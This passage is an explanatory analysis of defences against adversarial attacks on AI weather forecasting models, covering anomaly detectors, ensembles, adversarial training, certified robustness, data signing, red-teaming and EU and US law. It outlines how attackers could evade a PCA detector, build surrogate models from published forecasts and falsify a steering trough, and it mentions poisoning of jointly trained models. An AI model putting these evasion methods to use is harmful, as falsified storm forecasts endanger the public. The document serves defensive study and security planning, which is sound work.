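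A simplified calculation suggests that a looser threshold could catch many more attacks. Suppose the test covers five million independent values and an attack raises their variance by 0.08%. Chance alone typically shifts the measured variance of that many values by √(2/5,000,000), or about 0.063%, so the attack adds about 1.3 times the usual variation. A test that allows one false alarm per 1,000 clean states would catch about 3% of these attacks, while one that allows 50 per 1,000 would catch about 35%.

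To keep a forecast false for two days, an attacker would also have to alter about eight initial states. If the defender pooled all eight, the stricter test would catch the attack about 70% of the time.

A real centre would do much worse than this. Errors at neighbouring points are related, so five million values contain far less information than five million independent ones. The normal amount of noise also changes with the weather and the available observations. If it varies by even 1% from day to day, nobody will notice an increase of 0.08%. Imgrund and colleagues are right that this particular test would fail in practice.

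However, it measures only the amount of noise, and the danger of an attack comes from the pattern of the noise. In the earlier example with two inputs, a test based on size could not distinguish the change that moved the forecast landfall 25 km from the change of the same size that had no effect.

A defender could instead measure how much new data changes the forecast, though none of the attack studies tried this. The centre would run the AI model twice, once from the initial state produced by data assimilation and once from the short forecast that went into it. If a small correction to the initial state moved a storm's track much further than corrections of that size usually do, the centre should examine the correction. This check could raise false alarms, because genuine observations sometimes cause large shifts too, and it could miss an attacker who built up the shift over several forecast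 cycles.

### A test that looks for unusual patterns

*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* tests a detector that uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that explain most of the variation in a set of data. Suppose the temperatures in two neighbouring towns nearly always rise and fall together, and PCA keeps only that shared pattern. If both towns are 3 °C warmer than normal, the pattern reproduces their temperatures exactly. If one is 3 °C warmer and the other 3 °C colder, the shared part is zero, so PCA reconstructs both as normal and is wrong by 3 °C in each town. A large reconstruction error therefore indicates an unusual combination of values.

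The researchers fitted the detector to clean weather data from their set of 285 storms. They left out data from within seven days of any of the ten test storms, so that the detector could not learn from nearly identical weather. For each variable, they kept enough patterns to explain 95% of the variance. The detector's score is the average reconstruction error across 11 groups of variables, relative to the usual error for each. It raises an alarm when this score exceeds 95%, 98% or 99% of the scores for clean data.

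The detector caught ALA, the competing attack, every time. ALA's changes to GraphCast's input were on average almost nine times as large as Cyc-Attack's, and its average score was 165, compared with 0.8 for clean data. Cyc-Attack's average score was 1.12, slightly below the lowest detection threshold of 1.16.

The researchers then used examples of Cyc-Attack to improve the detector, giving more weight to the variables in which the attack most clearly raised the reconstruction error. They learned the weights from nine storms and tested the detector on the tenth, repeating this for each storm. The last column of the table shows how many false alarms each threshold would produce in a year of 1,460 initial states, or four a day.

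| Alarm threshold | Original detector | Detector trained on the attack | Expected false alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% of clean scores | 30% | 80% | 73 |
| Above 98% of clean scores | 10% | 70% | 29 |
| Above 99% of clean scores | 0% | 0% | 15 |

The 80% detection rate represents eight of ten storms, which is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The drop from 70% to zero also depends on very little data. The thresholds were set using fewer than 285 clean inputs, so about three unusual inputs determine the strictest threshold.

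The trained detector raised no false alarms in the test, which included only ten clean inputs. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would also raise none on ten clean inputs about 60% of the time, so this result is no reason to expect fewer than 73 false alarms a year.

The usefulness of those alarms depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker falsified one initial state a year and the detector had an 80% chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 90 would be real. Staff who found nothing wrong after dozens of alarms might stop taking them seriously. A centre could act on alarms only when a cyclone threatens land. If that happened on 20 days a year, staff using the lowest threshold would handle about four false alarms instead of 73. The thresholds may also suit those days better, since the clean data came from times when a cyclone had just formed.

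### Attackers who know about the detector

The Cyc-Attack program was not designed to evade the PCA detector. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could add its score to the quantities the program is meant to minimize. The score has a gradient, so this would require little new mathematics.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), a paper on forecasting in general, describes an attack of this kind. The program increases the forecast error in steps and checks after each one whether an alarm would sound. If it would, the program undoes that step and stops. One of the paper's detectors is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs data, so it detects unusual data in much the same way as PCA.

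An attacker could also make the changes look more like real weather, as the Chiba University method in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* already does. This method reduced the forecast rain less than Imgrund and colleagues' attack did, but a detector that looks for unnatural patterns would probably find fewer of them. Nobody has tested the method against such a detector.

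Some defences, known as purification, try to remove an attacker's changes to the input instead of detecting them. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, describes methods that move a suspicious input towards more typical data before the network uses it. It also stresses that these defences need testing against an attacker who knows exactly how they work, including the random numbers they use.

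Purification is riskier for weather than for photographs because the rare feature it removes could be a real hurricane. AI models that smooth away noise may already have this problem. Lizerbram and colleagues suggest that the tendency that helps FourCastNetv2 recover from noisy input could also make it misjudge the strength and duration of extreme events. Purification might also miss attacks made up of broad, smooth changes, such as those that moved Typhoon Chanthu's forecast track.

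### Comparing models

An agency could check an AI forecast by comparing it with one from a physics-based model. Imgrund and colleagues consider doing this only when the AI model forecasts extreme weather, which would keep most of its speed advantage. But this check would miss an attack that hides a storm, because a forecast of calm weather would never trigger it.

That objection is weaker for cyclones that already exist, because satellites show them regardless of the forecast. An agency could compare the models for every active storm, including those that no model forecasts to move towards land. ECMWF already runs physics-based and AI models side by side, so the comparison would take little extra work. The objection would still apply to storms that had not yet formed.

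AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based models, so a disagreement between the two would not prove that anyone had tampered with the data. If forecasters had rejected the AI tracks for Hurricane Isaias because they differed from the physics-based tracks, the official forecast would have been worse.

Two models that start from the same false initial state can both go wrong, as FuXi and WRF did for Chanthu, so agreement between models doesn't prove that a forecast is safe. A better comparison would run one AI model from two initial states prepared by different centres. Any difference between the forecasts would then come from the initial states rather than from model design.

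This comparison is difficult in practice because most AI models learned from ERA5, and another centre's initial state may differ from ERA5 in ways that make the forecast worse. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) presents a method that could help. The method starts from another system's estimate of the atmosphere, runs a short forecast, compares it with real observations and adjusts the estimate to suit the AI model. The researchers tested it on five global AI models, with initial estimates from the US GFS and from HealDA, an AI-based system. They aimed to make forecasts more accurate and did not test the method against an attack.

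Comparing forecasts started from two centres' initial states would protect well against someone who altered files at one centre. It would help less against a falsified satellite feed, because both centres may use the same satellite. The forecasts also differ without any tampering, so an agency would first need a record of the usual gap. A 240 km difference in a storm's predicted position three days ahead would be suspicious if the gap had rarely exceeded 100 km, but not if it often reached 250 km.

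### Ensembles

Running the same AI model many times gives little protection against altered input data. In the attack on GenCast, the falsified forecast was the median of a five-member ensemble. The members began with different random noise, but all used the same altered weather states. Physics-based ensembles have a similar weakness if a forecasting centre creates their starting states by adding small differences to a single estimate. If that estimate is false, all the members start near the wrong state.

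Using several different models makes attacks harder. Mahendran and colleagues point out that a change small enough to pass as natural noise might exist for one model but not for all of them together. If the change affects only some of the models, the wider spread of forecasts would also indicate uncertainty.

The two-input example illustrates the size of this benefit. In the first model, the landfall moves east by 30*a* − 40*b* km, where *a* is the change in wind and *b* the change in temperature. Suppose that in a second model it moves by 40*a* + 30*b*. The best attack on the first model moves its landfall 25 km but has no effect on the second. An attacker who knows both models can instead raise the wind by 0.495 and lower the temperature by 0.071. The total change is still 0.5, and both landfalls move about 18 km.

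If *k* models are equally sensitive but respond to unrelated patterns, an attacker can shift all their forecasts together only 1/√*k* as far as a single model's forecast, so using four models would halve the shift. Real models are trained on the same archive and describe the same atmosphere, so their sensitivities probably overlap, which would weaken the protection. Shifting all the forecasts would be much harder for an attacker who lacked some of the models' weights.

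### Training a model to resist attacks

Adversarial training is a common defence in image recognition. Developers attack their own model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\operatorname{mean}_{(X,Y)}\;\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\lVert f_\theta(X+\delta)-Y\rVert^2\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the change δ that makes the forecast from *X* as wrong as possible. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to bring that forecast closer to the real weather *Y*. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. Developers can avoid some of the extra computation by training on clean data first and using attacks only in a final round, as *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* does. Imgrund and colleagues still expect the method to need too much computation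 for leading weather models, or to make those models' forecasts worse.

A deeper problem, according to Mahendran and colleagues, is that a weather model should not ignore every small change in its input. A network that reads road signs should ignore a sticker because it does not change what the sign means, but a small change in the atmosphere can produce very different weather. A model trained to keep Typhoon Chanthu on the same track whatever happened to the surrounding trough would fail when a trough really did change.

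They therefore recommend training only on changes that exploit a fault in the model, where the forecast responds but the real atmosphere would not. The attack that raised forecast temperatures by nearly 25 °C is a good candidate, but many attacks on storm tracks are not. Developers could perhaps tell the two kinds apart by running the altered input through a physics-based model and treating its forecast as the correct answer. None of the attack studies tried this, and it would require more computing.

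Other fields face a similar trade-off. *INTARG* (2026), a paper on attacking forecasts in real time, notes that defences often involve a compromise between resistance to attacks, accuracy and computation. Nobody has measured how much accuracy weather models would lose for a given amount of protection.

Even partial protection could make attacks easier to detect, so resistance and detection are more useful together than either is alone. If training forced the attacker to make changes twice as large, the added variance would quadruple, from 0.08% to 0.32% in the simplified calculation above. In that calculation, the stricter test's detection rate would rise from about 3% to about 98%. The real improvement would be smaller, for the reasons given above.

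Imgrund and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, giving models their input on a more even grid, since the wide spacing near the equator may have made places there slightly easier to attack. GenCast already uses an evenly spaced mesh internally. An even input grid might help in the tropics, where many cyclones form, but the researchers say it would not remove the underlying weakness.

Models that several organisations train together need a different defence, because any of them could supply false training data. Chichifoi and colleagues tested one called the trimmed mean, in which the central server discards the highest and lowest proposed values for each weight and averages the rest. Under this defence, attacks meant to make all forecasts too cold raised the error by only 2% to 13%. The defence failed against attacks that created false hot squares on the map, which raised the error by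 281% to 603%. Honest organisations in different climates also propose different weights, so the server can't assume that an unusual value is malicious.

### Mathematical guarantees

A detector that catches known attacks may miss new ones. Certified robustness avoids this problem with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The usual method, randomised smoothing, runs the model many times with random noise added to the input and takes the most common answer.

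For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a storm will reach a particular coast, the formula in *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, reduces to

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the size of the noise, *p* is the share of runs that give the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. The answer cannot change if the total change to the input, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is less than *r*.

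Suppose a model has five million inputs, the noise is 0.1 standard deviations, and 90% of the runs send the storm to the coast. Then *r* is 0.1 × 1.28, or about 0.13. If the standard deviation of temperature is 20 °C, the guarantee covers an error of up to 2.6 °C at a single grid point. But if an attacker changes every input by the same fraction of its standard deviation, the guarantee covers temperature changes of only about 0.001 °C. Assuming a background error of 1 °C, the strongest attack on GenCast used typical temperature changes of 0.0025 or 0.05 °C, depending on how one interprets its budget. The guarantee would therefore cover the kind of isolated error that quality control can already catch, but not a coordinated attack.

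More noise would extend the guarantee but worsen the forecasts. FourCastNetv2's track forecast for Hurricane Florence deteriorated once the noise reached 20% of a standard deviation. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that smoothed image classifiers also tend to perform poorly unless developers train them on noisy data.

The method is also slow, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls its main weakness. Speed may matter less for AI weather models, since Google DeepMind already runs 1,000 forecasts at a time. But even if all 1,000 runs agreed, the guarantee would only roughly double, to about 2.5σ with 99.9% confidence.

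The closest existing method for storm tracks, *TrajRS* (2026), certifies predictions of where pedestrians will walk. It can guarantee that the best of several predicted paths stays within a set distance of the real one, or that all of them do. For a cyclone, that could mean guaranteeing that every forecast track stays within 200 km of the storm's real path. An agency could calculate this guarantee only afterwards, because nobody knows the real path when the forecast goes out. To use it on a live forecast, the agency would have to measure distances from a reference forecast, which might itself be false.

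A guarantee also means only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If a small change in a distant trough really would send a typhoon to a different country, an accurate model should have a small *r* for that storm.

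## Safeguards in forecasting agencies and in law

No detector or training method tested so far would reliably stop a well-designed attack on an AI weather model. Agencies therefore depend on keeping false data out of their systems and on staff who notice when a forecast looks wrong. In their white paper, Mahendran and colleagues similarly describe the remaining options as mostly procedural. Agencies would largely have to adopt them by choice, because neither EU nor US law appears to set security rules specifically for AI weather models.

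### Guarding instruments and their data

Weather services had to deal with tampering long before AI. In 1950, police in St Louis raided a weather-betting operation that reportedly took in $2.6 million a year. An essay in Aeon recounts that gamblers tried to bribe US weather officials to falsify temperatures, and altered government reports before they reached newspapers. St Louis responded with extra security. By the early 1950s, Missouri also had a law against "weather-ticket" lotteries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Banning the lotteries addressed the motive for tampering, which security alone did not. A betting market today could make tampering harder by settling on the median of three stations, so that a gambler would have to tamper with two of them.

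In *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising*, an op-ed for MIT Technology Review, Kuglitsch, Dramsch and colleagues (2026) call for weather services to monitor their stations continuously, partly to deter sabotage. They point out that careful checks take hours or days, but forecasts have to go out on schedule. A check that finishes after a forecast is issued can correct the record and protect the next forecast, but it can't protect the one already issued.

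Digital signatures could reveal changes made to a reading after it leaves the instrument. The station's computer uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each reading, and the forecasting centre checks the code with a matching public key. If someone changes 1,000 hPa to 996 hPa in transit, the check fails. Encryption, which Mahendran and colleagues recommend for satellite data, keeps outsiders from reading the data but does not by itself guarantee that changes will be detected.

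A signature proves where a reading came from, but not that it is accurate. If someone heated a station's thermometer, the station would still sign the false temperature, and a government could sign false data from its own satellite. Processing centres also alter readings for good reasons, such as calibration, and then have to sign the results themselves, so an intruder who controlled a centre could sign any data. If the agency kept the original signed readings, though, investigators could repeat the processing and compare the results.

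ECMWF divides its data centre networks into security zones and monitors the traffic between them, an approach called defence in depth. An intruder who gets into one zone faces another barrier before reaching the next. Such barriers need maintenance to work, but they might have stopped the 2014 intruder at NOAA from spreading between systems.

### Using only trusted sources

An agency could also refuse data from operators it does not trust. Imgrund and colleagues consider this necessary where safety is critical, as in military and space operations. They accept that excluding data may make forecasts less accurate, and that a determined attacker could still compromise a trusted source.

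The loss of accuracy depends on how many other instruments measure the same thing. In the simplest case, *n* independent observations with a typical error σ_o are combined with a short forecast with a typical error σ_b, and the error of the result is

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_b^2+n/\sigma_o^2}}$$

If σ_b is 2 hPa and σ_o is 1 hPa, dropping one of ten observations raises the error from 0.31 to 0.33 hPa, or about 5%. Dropping one of two raises it from 0.67 to 0.89 hPa, or about a third.

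Losing US data could also affect some forecasts more than others. Europe's Copernicus Climate Change Service calculated that the loss would have only a small effect on its forecasts, according to The Economist (2026). But officials who work on India's monsoon forecast warned that the forecast would be significantly less accurate without data from Argo, a network of floats that measure the ocean below its surface. Satellites cannot replace those measurements.

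Even a short gap in weather balloon data may matter. In April 2026, five tornadoes struck near Kansas City after that afternoon's forecast had given no chance of any. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) reports that missed or delayed balloon launches that morning could have contributed to the failed forecast. The National Weather Service denies that its models have got worse, and one failed forecast isn't enough to show whether they have.

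Deciding which countries' satellite data to trust is partly political. Of the nearly 100 weather satellites that supply data, Imgrund and colleagues count 49 run by US agencies, 14 by European agencies and 3 by Chinese agencies. A European centre would lose few of its sources if it excluded the Chinese satellites, but most of them if it used only European ones. Excluding a rival's satellites also doesn't protect against an intruder in a friendly country's system. NOAA, a US agency, was a trusted source when it was hacked in 2014.

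An agency could use all available data for its main forecast and, when a cyclone threatens land, run a second forecast from an initial state built only from trusted sources. If the two forecasts were close, the excluded sources could not be responsible for the predicted track. If they were far apart, forecasters would know to examine the excluded data. The agency would have to run data assimilation a second time.

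### Reporting incidents and rehearsing attacks

Observations pass through station operators, national weather services and forecasting centres. Kuglitsch and colleagues argue that each protects only its own part of this process, so anomalies must be reported to all of them and to the people who act on the forecast. In the Paris case, an early alert about the first temperature spike did not prevent the second.

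Suppose a satellite operator discovers that someone altered its data between 06:00 and 18:00. The forecasting centre needs those times to work out which initial states used the false readings. It also has to check later initial states, because each builds on a short forecast from the one before. The centre could then rerun the forecast without that satellite's data, if it had kept the input data.

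Mahendran and colleagues recommend being open about attempted attacks to maintain public trust. During a hurricane, agencies might do better to alert each other immediately and tell the public only once they know which forecasts are affected. This would avoid casting doubt on correct warnings, but agencies would need to agree on a time limit for telling the public, or they could end up concealing the attack.

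The white paper also recommends red-teaming, in which an agency appoints a group to attack the agency's systems and report what worked. It cites a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which notes the lack of standard benchmarks for data poisoning and evasion attacks. Agencies therefore have to rely more on red-teaming. International standards offer little help yet, although external auditors could check whether an agency manages its risks properly.

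The most useful exercise would test what the published experiments left out. A red team could control one satellite's readings in a copy of ECMWF's assimilation system and try to move a forecast storm over several cycles. The claim that one satellite is enough would look much weaker if the team failed despite having full knowledge of the system. If the team succeeded, the agency would learn which readings to protect. No agency appears to have published such a test.

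### What a human forecaster could notice

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, makes human experts responsible for evaluating AI output before it becomes a warning. WMO's *Artificial intelligence* also has them interpret uncertainty and consider how vulnerable local people are. Forecasters would catch some falsified forecasts easily, but others would look like good guidance.

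| False forecast | What could expose it | Why a forecaster might accept it |
|---|---|---|
| A storm with the wrong current position or strength | Satellite images and aircraft measurements | Few measurements far from land |
| A track that suddenly moves | Earlier forecasts and other models | Real forecasts also shift, and a gradual change looks like a trend |
| A track with no visible cause | Charts of the winds that steer the storm | AI models give no reasons and have often been right |
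| A track caused by a falsified trough | Balloon and satellite readings near the trough | The charts show the trough where the track requires it |
| A missing storm that has not yet formed | Forecasts from other initial states | Satellite images show no storm to contradict the forecast |

The falsified trough is the most difficult case. Forecasters normally check a surprising track by looking for a physical explanation, but the chart they consult comes from the same initial state as the forecast. In the Typhoon Chanthu experiment, the altered surroundings provided a sound meteorological explanation for the wrong track. To detect the falsification, a forecaster would have to question the trough itself and check the original observations, and would have little reason to do so if the changes were no larger than ordinary errors.

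The AI models' past successes could also make forecasters less suspicious. Those who saw the models get Hurricane Isaias right might be slower to question an unusual AI track that was false.

Software that explains AI forecasts might help. A saliency map, for example, uses the model's gradients to highlight the grid points that most influence its output. If a storm's track depended mainly on a few points in an unrelated part of the world, a forecaster could investigate. But Mahendran and colleagues warn that a small change in the input can completely alter an explanation while hardly affecting the forecast. An attacker can also search for changes that alter the forecast but not the explanation.

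These safeguards take time and staff. The National Hurricane Center issues its forecast three hours after the start of each cycle, which leaves little time to investigate individual readings. An agency that relies on experienced staff to catch false forecasts also becomes less secure when it loses them. According to Dineen, NOAA dismissed or bought out more than 1,000 employees in 2025, including dozens of senior meteorologists, and has since tried to rehire hundreds.

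### The dispute over public weights

Developers have published the weights of many leading AI weather models. This gives attackers white-box access, but it also lets weather services in poorer countries produce forecasts they otherwise could not. Training a model is expensive, but running one takes far less computing power than running a physics-based forecast. In a WMO pilot project in Malawi, forecasters run a Norwegian AI model with a software package from ECMWF, compare its output with their existing forecasts and judge whether that output is useful for early warnings. In October 2025, the WMO's congress endorsed open data and open-source tools as part of its plans for AI.

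Outside testing also depends on open models. Imgrund and colleagues could attack GenCast because Google had released it, and the researchers who redirected storms in GraphCast and FuXi forecasts needed access to those models too. If developers had kept the weights secret, weather agencies would know less about the weakness, and a hostile state might still have found it.

Mahendran and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between transparency and security but don't consider openness a serious problem in itself, because in most cases an attacker would still need to breach a system to use what they had learned. This argument is reasonable for outsiders but weaker for satellite operators and insiders, who already have access to data and lack only a way to calculate which changes to make.

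Withholding the weights would slow these attackers but not stop them, because they could train a surrogate on the agency's initial states and published forecasts. This might not take as long as Imgrund and colleagues expect. A 15-day forecast in six-hour steps has 60 steps, and the output of each becomes the input for the next. If an agency published every step in full, four forecasts a day would give an attacker about 87,600 training examples in a year. Forty years of ERA5 contain only about 58,400 six-hourly weather states. The attacker could also fine-tune a public model instead of training a new one. A developer could make this harder by publishing only storm tracks or a few variables, but other users would then lose the rest of the forecast too.

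A surrogate that makes the same forecasts as the original model may still have different gradients, so an attack designed on it could fail on the original. Changes optimised for GraphCast were much less effective in Pangu-Weather. But Typhoon Chanthu's track shifted in a physics-based model, which has no trained weights to steal. Keeping weights secret therefore helps more against attacks that exploit one network's faults than against those that exploit the atmosphere's own sensitivity.

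Google DeepMind has released an older cyclone model but not its successor, which falls between the two positions. Researchers can test the older model, and attackers have to guess how much the new one has changed. Developers could also give vetted researchers and weather services access to the current weights, although sharing them with more people would make leaks more likely.

Imgrund and colleagues reported their attack to GenCast's developers and hoped to work with them on countermeasures. They wrote only that they had started this process, and neither side appears to have published an outcome, though the attack code is already public. There may be no simple fix, because the weakness comes from how the network responds to its input and not from a software bug, which developers can usually patch.

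### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting. Weather models fall outside its strictest rules mainly because they are not on its list of high-risk uses. Mahendran and colleagues instead say that forecasting is left out because issuing weather warnings is a matter for sovereign states. This is doubtful, since the Act regulates some uses of AI by police, who also exercise the powers of a sovereign state.

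The closest entry on that list is critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), an AI system falls under this entry only if it is a safety component and its use concerns critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These areas do not include public weather warnings.

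SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough to make a system a safety component, so a cyclone model is arguably one because people may die if it fails. But it would still not meet the condition about infrastructure. The draft guidelines also exclude systems that only provide information and do not directly protect the infrastructure.

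Software that acts on a forecast automatically could count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a system that links water-level data to the management of locks for road traffic during floods. By the same reasoning, a system that uses wind forecasts to protect a power grid might qualify, even if the weather model behind it does not. The final guidelines may classify such systems differently. The Act's list of high-risk uses separately includes dispatching emergency services and setting their priorities.

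Even for the listed uses, the high-risk rules do not take effect until 2 December 2027. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that systems already in use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The white paper therefore proposes that meteorologists adopt voluntary codes based on two of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In line with Article 14, the people who supervise a model would understand its limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. In line with Article 15, agencies would prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, the model and its inputs. Mahendran and colleagues are also preparing practical guidelines that could serve as a template.

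Weather services could adopt such a code long before 2030, and they would have good reason to follow it because their work depends on public trust. But nobody could fine an agency that ignored it. It also would not cover private developers unless they signed it too, including Google DeepMind, which supplies the National Hurricane Center's most accurate track guidance.

### WMO guidance and US law

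The WMO (2025) call on AI stresses that national weather services should remain the "single official and authoritative voice" in their countries. This helps people recognise a forged warning or ignore a rival forecast during an emergency, but it does not protect them if the official forecast relies on false data.

In the call, the WMO also says that AI must complement existing forecasting methods, not replace them, according to Meteorological Technology International. The WMO wrote this for other reasons, but keeping physics-based models would also help against attacks, because forecasters could compare AI forecasts with theirs. WMO experts are developing ways to compare the accuracy, physical consistency and robustness of AI models before agencies use them. The WMO doesn't say whether robustness includes resistance to deliberate manipulation. Its guidance also carries no penalties for agencies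 that ignore it.

US law deals more directly with forged forecasts than with falsified data. Section 2074 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to 90 days in prison, to publish a counterfeit weather forecast or warning as the government's own. If an attacker caused the National Hurricane Center to issue a false forecast, the forecast would not be counterfeit in this sense, because the agency would really have issued it. Prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act instead, which covers unauthorised access and damage to government computers.

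Criminal law may deter a gambler or a dishonest employee, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign government that falsifies data from its own satellite. Federal agencies also have to follow general information security law, but such rules applied to NOAA in 2014 and did not prevent an intrusion that year.

### Whether to delay the use of AI models

Imgrund and colleagues want agencies to delay the large-scale use of AI weather models unless they can fully trust the data sources, but agencies have used these models routinely since 2025.

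Mahendran and colleagues describe the attacks as mostly theoretical. Their worst case is a disaster missed because of tampering, which they consider very unlikely. Kuglitsch and colleagues call the risks "relatively manageable for now" but expect them to grow. In their scenarios, traders falsify data to distort renewable energy forecasts and move electricity prices, and a state or saboteur triggers a false warning or suppresses a real one.

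Both groups have ties to the agencies that use these models. The white paper was written under a contract with ECMWF, and two of its three reviewers work there. Dramsch, who co-wrote the op-ed, helps develop ECMWF's AI model. Unlike most attack researchers, both groups know how the systems work in practice, but they have an interest in seeing AI forecasting succeed.

Taken literally, the condition set by Imgrund and colleagues would delay AI models indefinitely because, as they concede, an attacker may compromise a trusted source without anyone noticing. Going back to physics-based models would not remove the danger, because false data can also distort their forecasts.

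A delay would also make forecasts worse for every storm in order to prevent an attack on a few. Let *g* be the average benefit of AI forecasts per storm, *h* the extra loss from a successful attack, and *q* the amount by which using AI raises the chance of one. Agencies should use AI if

$$g > qh, \quad\text{or}\quad q < g/h$$

Molina and Rudik estimated that improvements in forecasts since 2007 save about $2 billion per US hurricane. Suppose AI saves another tenth of that, or $200 million, and a successful attack costs $2 billion. Delaying its use would make sense only if AI raised the chance of a successful attack by more than 10 percentage points per storm. If the attack hid a major hurricane and cost $20 billion, the threshold would be 1 percentage point.

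Nobody knows the true value of *q*, and these dollar amounts are only illustrative. Even 1 percentage point per storm would mean about one additional successful attack per 100 storms. The present risk is probably lower because of the practical obstacles to an attack, but it could rise as agencies rely more on AI and attackers have more to gain.

The other researchers who study attacks ask for safeguards that agencies could introduce while using AI. Arif and colleagues warn of serious consequences if agencies deploy the models without protection against attacks, and *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* calls for attention to security throughout the forecasting process.

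The case for delay is stronger when a change would remove existing protection. Kuglitsch and colleagues point to models that forecast directly from observations, without data assimilation to filter them, and to AI agents that could make decisions during a storm without human review. An agency could delay adopting either and still use AI forecasts for cyclone tracks. It could also keep its physics-based models running until a red team had tried and failed to shift a storm's forecast position in a system without them.
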